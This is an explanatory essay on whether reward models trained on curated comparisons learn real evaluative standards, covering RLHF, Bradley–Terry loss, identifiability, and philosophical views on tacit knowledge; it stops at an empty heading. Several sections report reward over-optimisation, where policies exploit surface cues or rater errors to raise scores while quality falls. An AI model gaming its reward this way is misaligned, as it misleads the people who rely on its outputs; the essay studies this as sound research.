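# Can reward models learn evaluative standards from curated comparisons?

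## How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model, so that people do not have to judge every output. Developers train it on comparisons, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt, such as two summaries of one article, and a label recording which one a person thought was better. After training on enough comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that nobody has labelled, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI and other companies used to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions.

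Raters label the comparisons. A competent rater judges by an evaluative standard, which is a set of weighted considerations for telling better from worse, even in unfamiliar cases. The labels record only the verdicts. A reward model may learn to predict the verdicts by learning the considerations behind them, or by relying on surface cues, such as length, that correlate with quality in the data but aren't part of it. Researchers disagree about which happens and how much choosing comparisons carefully can change that.

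### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It needs a reward function, a rule that turns each outcome into a number. A game's score can serve as this number, but tasks like answering an email or running a business have no such score. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attributed part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. They proposed learning the reward function from users' feedback. They assumed that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, much as image classifiers learned to tell cats from dogs without anyone defining the difference. They also assumed that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They conceded that this is not true of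 tasks such as yes-or-no questions, but thought evaluation becomes easier than production again if the user also asks for an explanation. They warned that the approach might not succeed.

A year earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had tried the idea on a simulated robot in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but a person who watches two short clips can say which looks more like one. After 900 such choices, which took less than an hour, the robot performed one backflip after another and landed upright. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

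OpenAI then applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then used the reward models to train summarisers. People preferred the smaller summariser's summaries to those written by the posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Raters preferred the outputs of their InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

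### The procedure

Developers begin by sampling outputs. For each post, Stiennon and colleagues collected the original human-written summary, along with summaries from the current and initial versions of the model and from several baselines.

Raters then choose between them. In the summarisation project, the better summary was the one that more faithfully conveyed the post to a reader who could not see it. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by showing raters four to nine outputs at once and asking for a ranking. A ranking of four outputs yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one pool, the reward model overfitted (it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones) after a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by putting all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training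 step.

Next comes the fitting of scores to the choices, which the Bradley–Terry model below describes. Developers can then use the scores in two ways. They can have the model generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N. Or they can train the policy, the model that produces the outputs, to raise its score by reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy this reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$:

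$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability the policy now gives to the output, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The team can then collect new comparisons between the improved policy's outputs and repeat the steps.

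### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The derivation by Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, starts from the idea that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

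Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a model that can output any number, so one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and lets the score $r$ range freely. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the scores under which the raters' actual choices were most probable. For a single pair with a chosen output $c$ and a rejected output $d$, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

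$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_d).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen output a score of 1.2 and the rejected one a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the rater had chosen the other output, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have produced the same figures, because only the gap enters the formula. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but this is a convention and adds no information. If 69 of 100 raters prefer the first output to the second, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8. The gap thus expresses only how often raters would choose one output over the other, so a trivial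 flaw that everybody notices produces a larger gap than a serious flaw that most raters overlook.

Some developers have tried to account for the strength of the preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the reward model's two scores in the loss formula. If raters gave one output 5 points and the other 2, the margin could be 3, and the model would need a wider gap to reach the same loss. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank.

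*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a pair's influence on the model is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of its label. In the example, that is 0.31 for the label as given and 0.69 for the reverse. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect, while a pair that it confidently ranks the other way has nearly the full effect. This helps correct the model's mistakes, but it also means that a wrong label has the most effect when the model was confidently right. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater errors by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. No choice then has a predicted probability below 5%, so the loss on a single label cannot exceed about 3.

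Nothing in the formula restricts what the score may depend on, and more than one standard may fit the same set of comparisons.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model returns the number $r$ directly. To build one, developers take a trained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one number. A generative reward model keeps the ability to write and uses it to write out reasoning about the prompt and the outputs before giving its verdict. This is still the usual division, though *RRC* (2026) and other recent papers call the scalar kind "discriminative".

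According to *CAMEL* (2026), scalar reward models are efficient and stable but output only a number, whereas generative models write a judgement that people can read, which takes more compute the longer it is. The written judgement may not accurately describe what determined the model's verdict.

Some generative reward models need no comparisons. A developer can instead instruct a capable language model to act as an impartial judge and state part of the standard in the prompt. Lambert reproduces an early and influential prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider, and instructs the judge to disregard the length and order of the answers.

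Some generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, do learn from comparisons, but the mathematics is harder because the model can reason about the same pair in many ways and reach either verdict. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) shows that the probability of a preference becomes a ratio of averages over all the reasoning the model might have written, and training has to estimate this ratio from samples. The starting model also matters. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Nvidia's researchers built a scalar reward model from an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters but failed to build a generative one from it. They succeeded with a model that already reasoned before answering, which suggests that training on comparisons relies on an existing ability to reason more than it creates one.

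*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that generates principles for each case and critiques the outputs against them. It repeats this several times and determines the final score by a vote.

One argument for written reasoning is that it may help reward models judge unfamiliar material. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists poor performance on data unlike the training set as a fault of scalar models. An early experiment in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) supports this. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons for testing reward models, a Bradley–Terry model trained on other data did worse than chance. The best model trained to name the winner without reasoning scored 70.8%, and a language model given only a judging prompt scored 76.6%. This is one experiment with 2024 models,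 and it does not establish that scalar models must fail in this way.

### What curation can consist of

Curated comparisons are those that someone has carefully selected, filtered, corrected or written. Adding more comparisons, without curating them, improves a reward model slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%.

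Curation can begin with selecting and training the raters. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarisation, raters had favoured summaries that copied from the source, many of which the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored their agreement with the researchers throughout. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants on, among other things, their ability to spot harmful outputs.

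Instructions to raters also determine which standard the labels reflect. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished model, because that was what the researchers really cared about. A reward model that learned the training standard perfectly would still have had the wrong priorities for the final evaluation.

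Developers can also influence what a reward model learns by choosing which pairs to compare. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), to limit the influence of length. Developers can also construct pairs by rule, without raters. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer samples one answer with that instruction and one without it, then uses a few lines of code to confirm which answer follows it.

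Filtering happens after raters have labelled the pairs. Christiano and colleagues discarded every pair that a rater marked as impossible to compare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger collection of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated. People made the careful judgements, and language models extended these to the rest under human guidance.

Correction is the most laborious form of curation. A more careful reader rechecks a doubtful pair and either reverses the label or rewrites one of the outputs so that the two differ only in the way that matters. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small improvements to existing summaries in this way, but used the resulting pairs to test their reward models rather than train them.

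### Fitted labels and an acquired standard

A reward model can predict labels well without having learned the standard behind them. Developers usually test it on held-out comparisons, which tend to come from the same raters, kinds of prompts and models as the training data. A surface cue that correlates with quality in the training data therefore correlates with it in the test data too. Lambert calls accuracy on such benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and its accuracy is a proxy for how useful it is in training a policy. To show that a reward model has learned the standard, a test has to include comparisons where the cue and the standard can favor different responses.

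One such test is agreement with competent raters on new kinds of case. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the unfamiliar raters and 72.4% accurate on the familiar ones. They had evidently learned more than the habits of particular people, but this was only a partial test because the kinds of task were the same as in training. Stiennon and colleagues applied reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (66.9%). News articles differ from Reddit posts, but the task is still summarisation, and much of what makes a summary good is the same in both.

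Another test is to alter the outputs and see whether the verdict changes. Someone who holds a standard changes their verdict when a relevant feature changes, but not when only irrelevant ones do. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the better outputs in a dataset are detailed or polite, training can make a reward model give more weight to detail and politeness on all prompts, including those where they don't matter. The summarisation models gave mixed results. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changed its meaning but hardly its wording, the larger reward model preferred the correct version 97.2% of the time. It also preferred summaries with small improvements by raters 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the figure fell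 to 62.6%, compared with 76.4% for people. The test requires knowing which features are irrelevant, and this is hard to settle for length because deciding how much to leave out is part of summarising.

The most demanding test of a reward model is whether its scores still track quality when a policy is trained to raise them. Training favours outputs that score highly, so it tends to find outputs that are unlike any in the comparisons and that the reward model misjudges. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. In some runs the program learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model. Light training improved the summaries.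 With further training, raters liked the summaries less while the predicted quality stayed high, an effect known as over-optimisation. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

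## Four answers to the question

People who accept these results still disagree about whether better comparisons could teach a reward model the standard itself. Some think well-chosen examples can convey a standard that nobody can write down. Others expect the model to learn whatever feature most easily separates better outputs from worse ones. Some researchers would rather write out the criteria as fully as they can, and others think raters' errors set the limit on what the model can learn. One person can hold several of these positions. Many of the arguments predate reward models and come from philosophers who asked how people learn to judge.

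### Examples can carry an unwritten standard

The best-known account of knowledge that people have but cannot state is Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually can't explain how, and she may even have a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi thought that judgement often works the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the list until they have practised applying it at the bedside. Almost everyone can pick out a friend's face at a glance, though any description of it would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could choose the closest matches, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

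Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. A speaker attends to what a word means and relies on its sound. If she attends to the sound, for example by repeating "table" twenty times, the meaning fades. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses. People can rely on such details only while attending to something else, so a person who tries to list the details behind her judgement disturbs it. A rater who finds an essay well argued may be relying on dozens of its features, and the reasons she gives afterwards may leave most of them out.

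People pass on such knowledge by example. In a passage in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi describes an apprentice who learns the rules of a craft by watching and copying a master, including rules that the master does not know he follows. But when a teacher points to an example, the learner still has to use his intelligence to discover what the teacher could not tell him. A labelled comparison is a way of pointing to an example, so whether it teaches a standard depends on what the learner can work out from it.

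The sociologist Harry Collins looked for such knowledge in laboratories. When several of them tried to copy a newly designed laser, no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and all who succeeded had learned something crucial from personal contact. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reported that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly a vibrating piece of it loses energy. He attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. These cases show that written instructions can fall short, but the scientists who succeeded could discuss their difficulties with people who knew the work, while a reward model that learns from comparisons receives only verdicts.

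Collins's work also offers doubtful support for teaching machines by example. According to the description of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* at Chicago Reference, he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. According to the review *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins uses collective tacit knowledge to explain why people, unlike machines, can act on their understanding of a social situation.

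Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, adopt Collins's idea but do not restrict it to people. They point out that reviewers of the same paper agree only slightly more often than chance, but journals sort research into fairly consistent levels of quality over decades. They conclude that the standard lies in the institution and that no single reviewer can put it into words. On this account, a language model will not learn good judgement from criteria in a prompt, but it may learn it from training on the record of which journals published which work. They cite the economist David Autor, who expected machine learning to get round Polanyi's problem by learning from outcomes rather than instructions. They concede that the record is only a proxy for merit and that a model may inherit a bias against novel work.

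If verdicts reveal a standard, it matters whose verdicts they are. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, held that few people are qualified to judge a work of art. He thought a good critic needs good sense, a fine perception of small differences, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and he took the joint verdict of such critics to be the standard. He put special emphasis on comparison because he thought people learn how much praise a work deserves only by comparing it with others. Even a crude painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, which will impress a viewer who has seen nothing better. Hume admitted that qualified critics are hard to find, but he thought that who they are is a question of fact, open to evidence and argument like any other.

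Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, appeal to Hume's joint verdict to justify training a model on pairs of papers in which the more cited paper counts as the better. They also appeal to Kant, who described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how others might judge. The appeal to Hume is loose, because he counted only the verdicts of people who met a demanding test, while anyone who publishes a paper can cite another. He also thought that some differences of taste are blameless: a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which of them is best. A reward model trained on the preferences of readers of all three ages may learn an average that none of them holds. Hume's views on taste also extend well beyond these passages from "Of the Standard of Taste", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia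 of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, discussions that concentrate on that essay misrepresent how his theory fits into the rest of his philosophy.

The philosopher John McDowell made a related argument about ethics in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). However carefully people turn their view of how to live into a code, he argued, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike them as wrong. This can happen even if they haven't changed their minds, because no formula could capture their view. McDowell described a kind person as reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, a sensitivity that upbringing develops and that shows in judgements about particular cases. On this account, a written principle is a rough summary of such judgements and holds only for the most part. If the standard for good research or good writing is like this, a reward model that learns from a code learns only a rough summary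 of the standard, while one that learns from cases at least has the judgements themselves to learn from.

These philosophers had human learners in mind, who bring a great deal to each example. Their arguments apply to reward models only if a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet seen any comparisons, also brings enough. Its training text includes book reviews, teachers' feedback, referees' reports, and drafts alongside their revisions. A model can predict how a critic will respond to an essay more easily if it represents how good the essay is. If it already has such a representation, the labels only need to pick it out, from the many things the model represents, as the one that should determine the score. A small number of careful comparisons might be enough for that. Gong and colleagues accept only part of this argument. They think a model also needs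 access to a field's past decisions, because pretraining alone has not given it the field's judgement.

If this view is right, a small set of comparisons from good judges should teach a reward model a lot, and more capable pretrained models should need fewer comparisons. The reward model should agree with competent raters on kinds of output that the comparisons did not include. Models trained on the same comparisons should mostly agree on new cases. A written list of criteria should add little, and a model that has to justify its verdict might even judge worse.

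### Comparisons teach whatever separates the pairs

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are smaller than 57 and 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions. She may protest that she had a method in mind, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can raise the same doubt about what she meant by "counting". She may also reply that she would have answered 125 at any time in the past, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what she would have answered does not settle what she ought to have answered.

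Kripke thought the puzzle threatened the idea that there is any fact about what a person means. Critics of learning from comparisons need only its starting point, that a finite set of cases fits many rules. Suppose an excellent judge has labelled a hundred pairs of essays, and in every pair the better essay is both better argued and longer. The rule "prefer the better argued" fits all hundred labels. So does "prefer the longer", and so does "prefer the better argued up to 2,000 words, and beyond that the longer". The judge's skill doesn't help to choose between these rules, because all three fit every label she gave.

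People do usually continue a series of examples in the same way. Kripke's solution was that a community counts someone as having grasped addition when her answers agree with everyone else's. McDowell replied that the puzzle arises only if we assume that following a rule always involves interpreting it, and that people who grow up in a shared practice can understand its rules without interpreting them. Either answer helps a reward model only if the model has enough in common with people to continue the examples as they would. Whether pretraining gives it enough in common with them is a factual question that the philosophical argument doesn't settle.

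Training also favours some of the rules that fit the comparisons over others, because a pair loses its influence once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Suppose that length correctly predicts the winner in 90 of 100 pairs and is easy to detect, while quality of argument predicts it in all 100 but is hard to detect. The model will tend to learn length first. The 90 pairs then have little further effect on training, and only the other ten push the model towards a better rule. It can rank those ten correctly by learning to assess arguments, but also by memorising something peculiar to each. A common, simple cue therefore has an advantage over a subtle consideration, even when every label is correct.

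The same reasoning applies to the claim that pretraining has already supplied a representation of quality. A model that predicts text well will also represent whether an essay sounds scholarly, resembles prize-winning work, or would please most readers. These features correlate with quality in most data, and a few labels are less able than many to distinguish them from it. Quality may be confounded with a fashionable topic in journals' decisions, and with the size of the field's readership in citations.

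On this view, the best use of curation is to add pairs in which the cue points to the worse response, such as a short essay that argues better than a long one. But curators can do this deliberately only for cues they have thought of. A tacit criterion makes the problem worse, because nobody can construct a pair that differs only in a quality that nobody can describe. Curators can still ask good judges about a wider variety of cases, which rules out some rival rules without anyone having to name them, though others will always remain.

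If so, a reward model should score well on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data, and much worse on comparisons where ranking by the cue and ranking by the standard give different results. Reward models with equal scores on held-out comparisons should differ in how they rate other material. Adding more comparisons of the same kind should hardly help, while adding a few that break the link between the cue and quality should help a great deal. A policy trained against such a reward model should produce more and more of the cue.

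### Criteria should be written down as far as possible

Even if a reward model has learned a good standard from examples, its developers cannot read that standard. When the model gives an essay a low score, they can't tell whether the cause is a weak argument or an unfamiliar dialect. To correct the score, they have to find or commission comparisons that shift it in the right direction, and hope that these don't also change other scores. With a written criterion, they can find the sentence at fault and change it. The same difficulty arises when priorities change. Developers can quickly reverse a written order of priorities, such as helpfulness before truthfulness, but labels that people gave under the old order will still reflect it.

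A version of this argument appears in the discussion of an essay on AI and philosophy from Forethought, a research organisation. Because nobody can check most answers in philosophy, one proposal was to make AI systems reason well in fields where people can check the answers, and then to rely on the same ways of reasoning in philosophy. A participant suggested adding philosophical cases in which people are confident of the right view. Another objected that knowing how to reason involves more than extrapolating from labelled examples, because people can also ask whether the norms a system follows are plausible in themselves. Whoever labels the philosophical cases already relies on some view of how to do philosophy, and it seems better to state that view openly so that others can dispute it.

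Hume saw a use for written principles even where they add nothing to a good critic's taste. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The men's taste was just as good before anyone found the key, but they could not have proved it. Hume compared the general rules of art to the key. With a rule, a good critic can show a bad one that a principle he already accepts where he feels its force also covers the case in dispute. Without the rule, the bad critic can go on insisting on his own reaction. Developers who doubt a reward model's verdict are in a similar position if the model outputs only a number.

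Advocates of written criteria can also question how much knowledge is really beyond words. According to the philosophical essay *tacit knowledge* (2020), Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell suggests a definition of the tacit only as what they cannot tell, which depends on what counts as telling. If good judges know something definite, it should be possible to say something about it, and if it never is, one may doubt that there is anything they know. Collins, quoted by Kiesling in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, complained that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge is by definition open to description. Polanyi allowed that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts behind a skill, though he thought such studies were always incomplete. He also described experiments in which people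 learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Once someone had identified the right ones, they were easy to notice. The lack of a stated criterion is therefore weak evidence that it would be impossible to state one.

The main difficulty with written criteria is that somebody still has to apply them. Hume remarked that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but that critics turn out to mean very different things by these words when they judge particular works. He saw little merit in stating true general precepts, since a word like "charity" already implies that one should be charitable. Polanyi argued that every explicit statement has a tacit part, because a person has to understand how it bears on experience. A criterion such as "the argument should be original" leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts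 as original. More specific criteria require less judgement. Almost anyone can tell, for example, whether a summary of a trial mentions the verdict. But specific criteria cover fewer cases, and McDowell's objection returns when someone applies them to a case that their writer did not foresee. The defence of writing criteria down "as far as possible" allows for this, since people would state what they can and use examples and judgement for the rest.

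If most of the standard can be put into words, adding written criteria to the same comparisons should improve a reward model's judgments, especially on unfamiliar kinds of output. Raters who use the criteria should agree with one another more often. Developers should be able to trace a wrong judgment to its cause and correct the model by editing the criteria, without collecting new labels. If most of the standard is tacit, accuracy should stop rising even as developers add more criteria.

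### The raters are the limit

Comparisons that are free of surface cues can also teach the wrong thing if the people who labelled them were wrong. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer a fluent answer with a hidden mistake to a plain, correct one. The reward model will learn to score the fluent answer higher, and labels from ten thousand raters who make the same mistake would only help it estimate the gap in scores more precisely. Errors that differ from rater to rater tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but an error that most raters share is part of what the reward model is trained to predict, so a model that fits the labels perfectly will reproduce it.

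Hume's account of the unqualified critic explains why raters might share errors. Someone without practice notices only the most obvious qualities of a work. On a first reading, in a "flutter or hurry of thought", the reader misses how the parts fit together, and some florid kinds of beauty please at first but soon lose their appeal. A rater who reads two long answers once, under time pressure, is in a similar position. Learning by example does not protect against such errors, as Polanyi's account of the apprentice shows. The apprentice cannot yet analyse why the master's way of working succeeds, so he has to trust the master and imitate him uncritically, and he will learn any bad habits the master has.

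The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described the kind of work in which such errors should be hardest to remove. In discussing whether AI systems could take over research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, he sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. Normal science is less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics let researchers settle many disagreements. In what he calls conceptual research, neither helps much, and people can only think about a claim and argue over it. His examples include philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because it made predictions that others could test.

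Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, since disagreements in these fields are widespread and persistent. He does not claim that human judgement there is worthless, and he thinks philosophy and ethics have made some progress. But some alignment research is conceptual, including critiques of plans that nobody can yet test, and researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Anyone who wants to train a model on expert judgement therefore has to decide which experts to believe. He adds that people assessing a colleague's work usually have reason to think the colleague was trying to do good research. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to learn more from the text itself. The UK AI Security Institute has raised a related worry about what it calls fuzzy tasks.

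A common reply is that judging an argument is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues assumed something like this for many tasks when they proposed reward modelling, and Forethought's essay makes the same claim about philosophy. If it holds, raters may recognise good arguments they could not have written, and a policy can improve well beyond what they could write. A participant in the essay's discussion replied that this was not at all obvious. The claim may be unusually weak in philosophy, where a persuasive essay on a contested question can be very hard to refute even when it is wrong. This is much less common with mathematical claims.

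The stronger counter-reply is that a rater may not notice what both arguments in a comparison leave out. A researcher can usually check an AI system's claim that her paper has overlooked a specific point, but she has no comparable way to confirm a claim that nothing is missing. Similarly, if one argument raises a decisive consideration and the other omits it, a human rater may see its importance at once, even if she would never have thought of it herself. If both omit it, she will choose on other grounds, and her label will reward whichever argument is better in those respects. Comparisons can thus extend a rater's judgement, but only as far as someone or something has supplied the missing points.

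Carlsmith answers that other fields face the same problem. Nobody can confirm that a model has proposed the best available design for a computer program, yet developers still train models to make useful proposals. For research at the level of the best human experts, a model need not find every consideration. It may be enough for it to raise those it has already learned about, or to do this no worse than people do. This answer is reasonable for a system that generates ideas but less reassuring for a reward model, because failing to penalise an omission gives the policy an incentive to make it.

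He also suggests a way to gather evidence about questions that people cannot judge. If people can assess problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, they can train a model on the easiest problems, test it on the next level, and use the result to estimate how it will do on the hardest. A critic replied that a model that passes this test might have learned to recognise either good research or research that looks good to people, because both produce the same verdicts at the levels where people judge well.

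If the raters' judgment limits what a reward model can learn, the model should make mistakes in the same kinds of cases as the raters, and in the same direction. More labels from the same people should make it more consistent but not more accurate. Better-qualified raters, or the same raters with more time and help, should improve it. When someone later establishes the correct answer, the model's most confident mistakes should be concentrated in cases the raters also got wrong. A policy trained against the reward model should become convincing faster than it becomes accurate.

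### Where the four answers part

The disagreements come down to these points:

- **Whether comparisons can determine a single standard.** By themselves they cannot, if the argument from Kripke's puzzle is sound. Those who trust examples reply that pretraining supplies what is missing.
- **Whether surface cues are the usual result of training.** People who trust examples can treat them as a fault that better examples will remove. Their critics expect each correction to leave other cues in place.
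- **What makes an example good.** It may be the skill of the judge who labelled it, or it may be how well the pair separates quality from the features that usually go with it.
- **Whether a reward model can judge better than its raters.** Gong and colleagues think that the combined record of many reviewers contains more than any one of them knows. Combining verdicts cannot remove an error that nearly all of the reviewers share.
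- **Whether written criteria improve judgement.** They may correct it and open it to challenge, or they may replace a good judge's sense of the whole with a poorer list.
- **Whether a learned standard holds up when a policy trains against it.** If the model has learned the standard, true quality should rise along with the score. If it has learned a cue or the raters' errors, the two should come apart as training continues.

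## Whether comparisons determine a single standard

Kripke's sceptic had only a finite number of sums to work with. Unlimited comparisons from raters who never made a mistake would remove some of the uncertainty about the raters' standard, but not all of it. Simple algebra shows which uncertainty would remain.

### What unlimited labels leave open

Take a reward model with scores $r(x,y)$ and add a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the output. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the number cancels:

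$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The scores for one prompt could all rise by 5 and those for another fall by 20, and no comparison between answers to the same prompt would reveal it. These shifts do no harm when a developer only ranks answers to the same prompt, as in best-of-N. They also don't change which policy earns the most reward, because every answer to a prompt gains or loses the same amount. But scores for different prompts are not comparable. A developer who keeps only the training examples that score above 3, or who decides from average scores that a model writes better poems than proofs, is relying on differences that the comparisons don't determine.

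Comparisons can leave a standard only partially identifiable, which means that several answers remain consistent with the data however much of it there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the extent of this ambiguity for several kinds of data by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Unlimited data can identify the right group but not the right function within it, which matters only if functions in the group lead to different results in the intended use. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons between complete courses of behaviour determine the total reward of each course, up to one constant added to all of them, if raters err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

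They allowed raters to compare courses of behaviour that start from different situations, so a single constant applies to all of them. In a language model's training data, the two outputs being compared normally share a prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. Raters could link these constants by judging whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to another, though they might struggle to say what that means.

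The size of a preference inferred from comparisons depends on how raters are assumed to err. Under Bradley–Terry, a preference that 69 of 100 raters share corresponds to a reward gap of 0.8, and one that 99 share corresponds to a gap of 4.6, which is 5.7 times as large. If the raters' errors are assumed to follow a normal distribution instead, the same choices give a ratio of 4.7.

Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons reveal even less when raters never err, because perfect comparisons give only the order of the outputs, while errors of the right form also show how far apart they are. Suppose raters always prefer an excellent answer to a fair one and a fair one to a bad one. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do scores of 3, 2 and 0. A policy that gives excellent and bad answers equally often averages 1.5 under both sets of scores. A policy that always gives fair answers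 averages 1 under the first set and 2 under the second, so the two sets disagree about which policy is better. Raters could settle this by choosing between a certain fair answer and an even chance of an excellent or a bad one. Enough choices between such gambles would determine the scores except for their unit and zero point.

These results assume unlimited data and raters whose errors exactly follow the assumed model. They also apply only to outputs the comparisons cover. Skalse and colleagues note that if a learned reward function is later used in very different situations, its values there will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's tendencies. This is a serious limit for a reward model, since a standard is supposed to apply to new cases.

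### Preferences and mistakes

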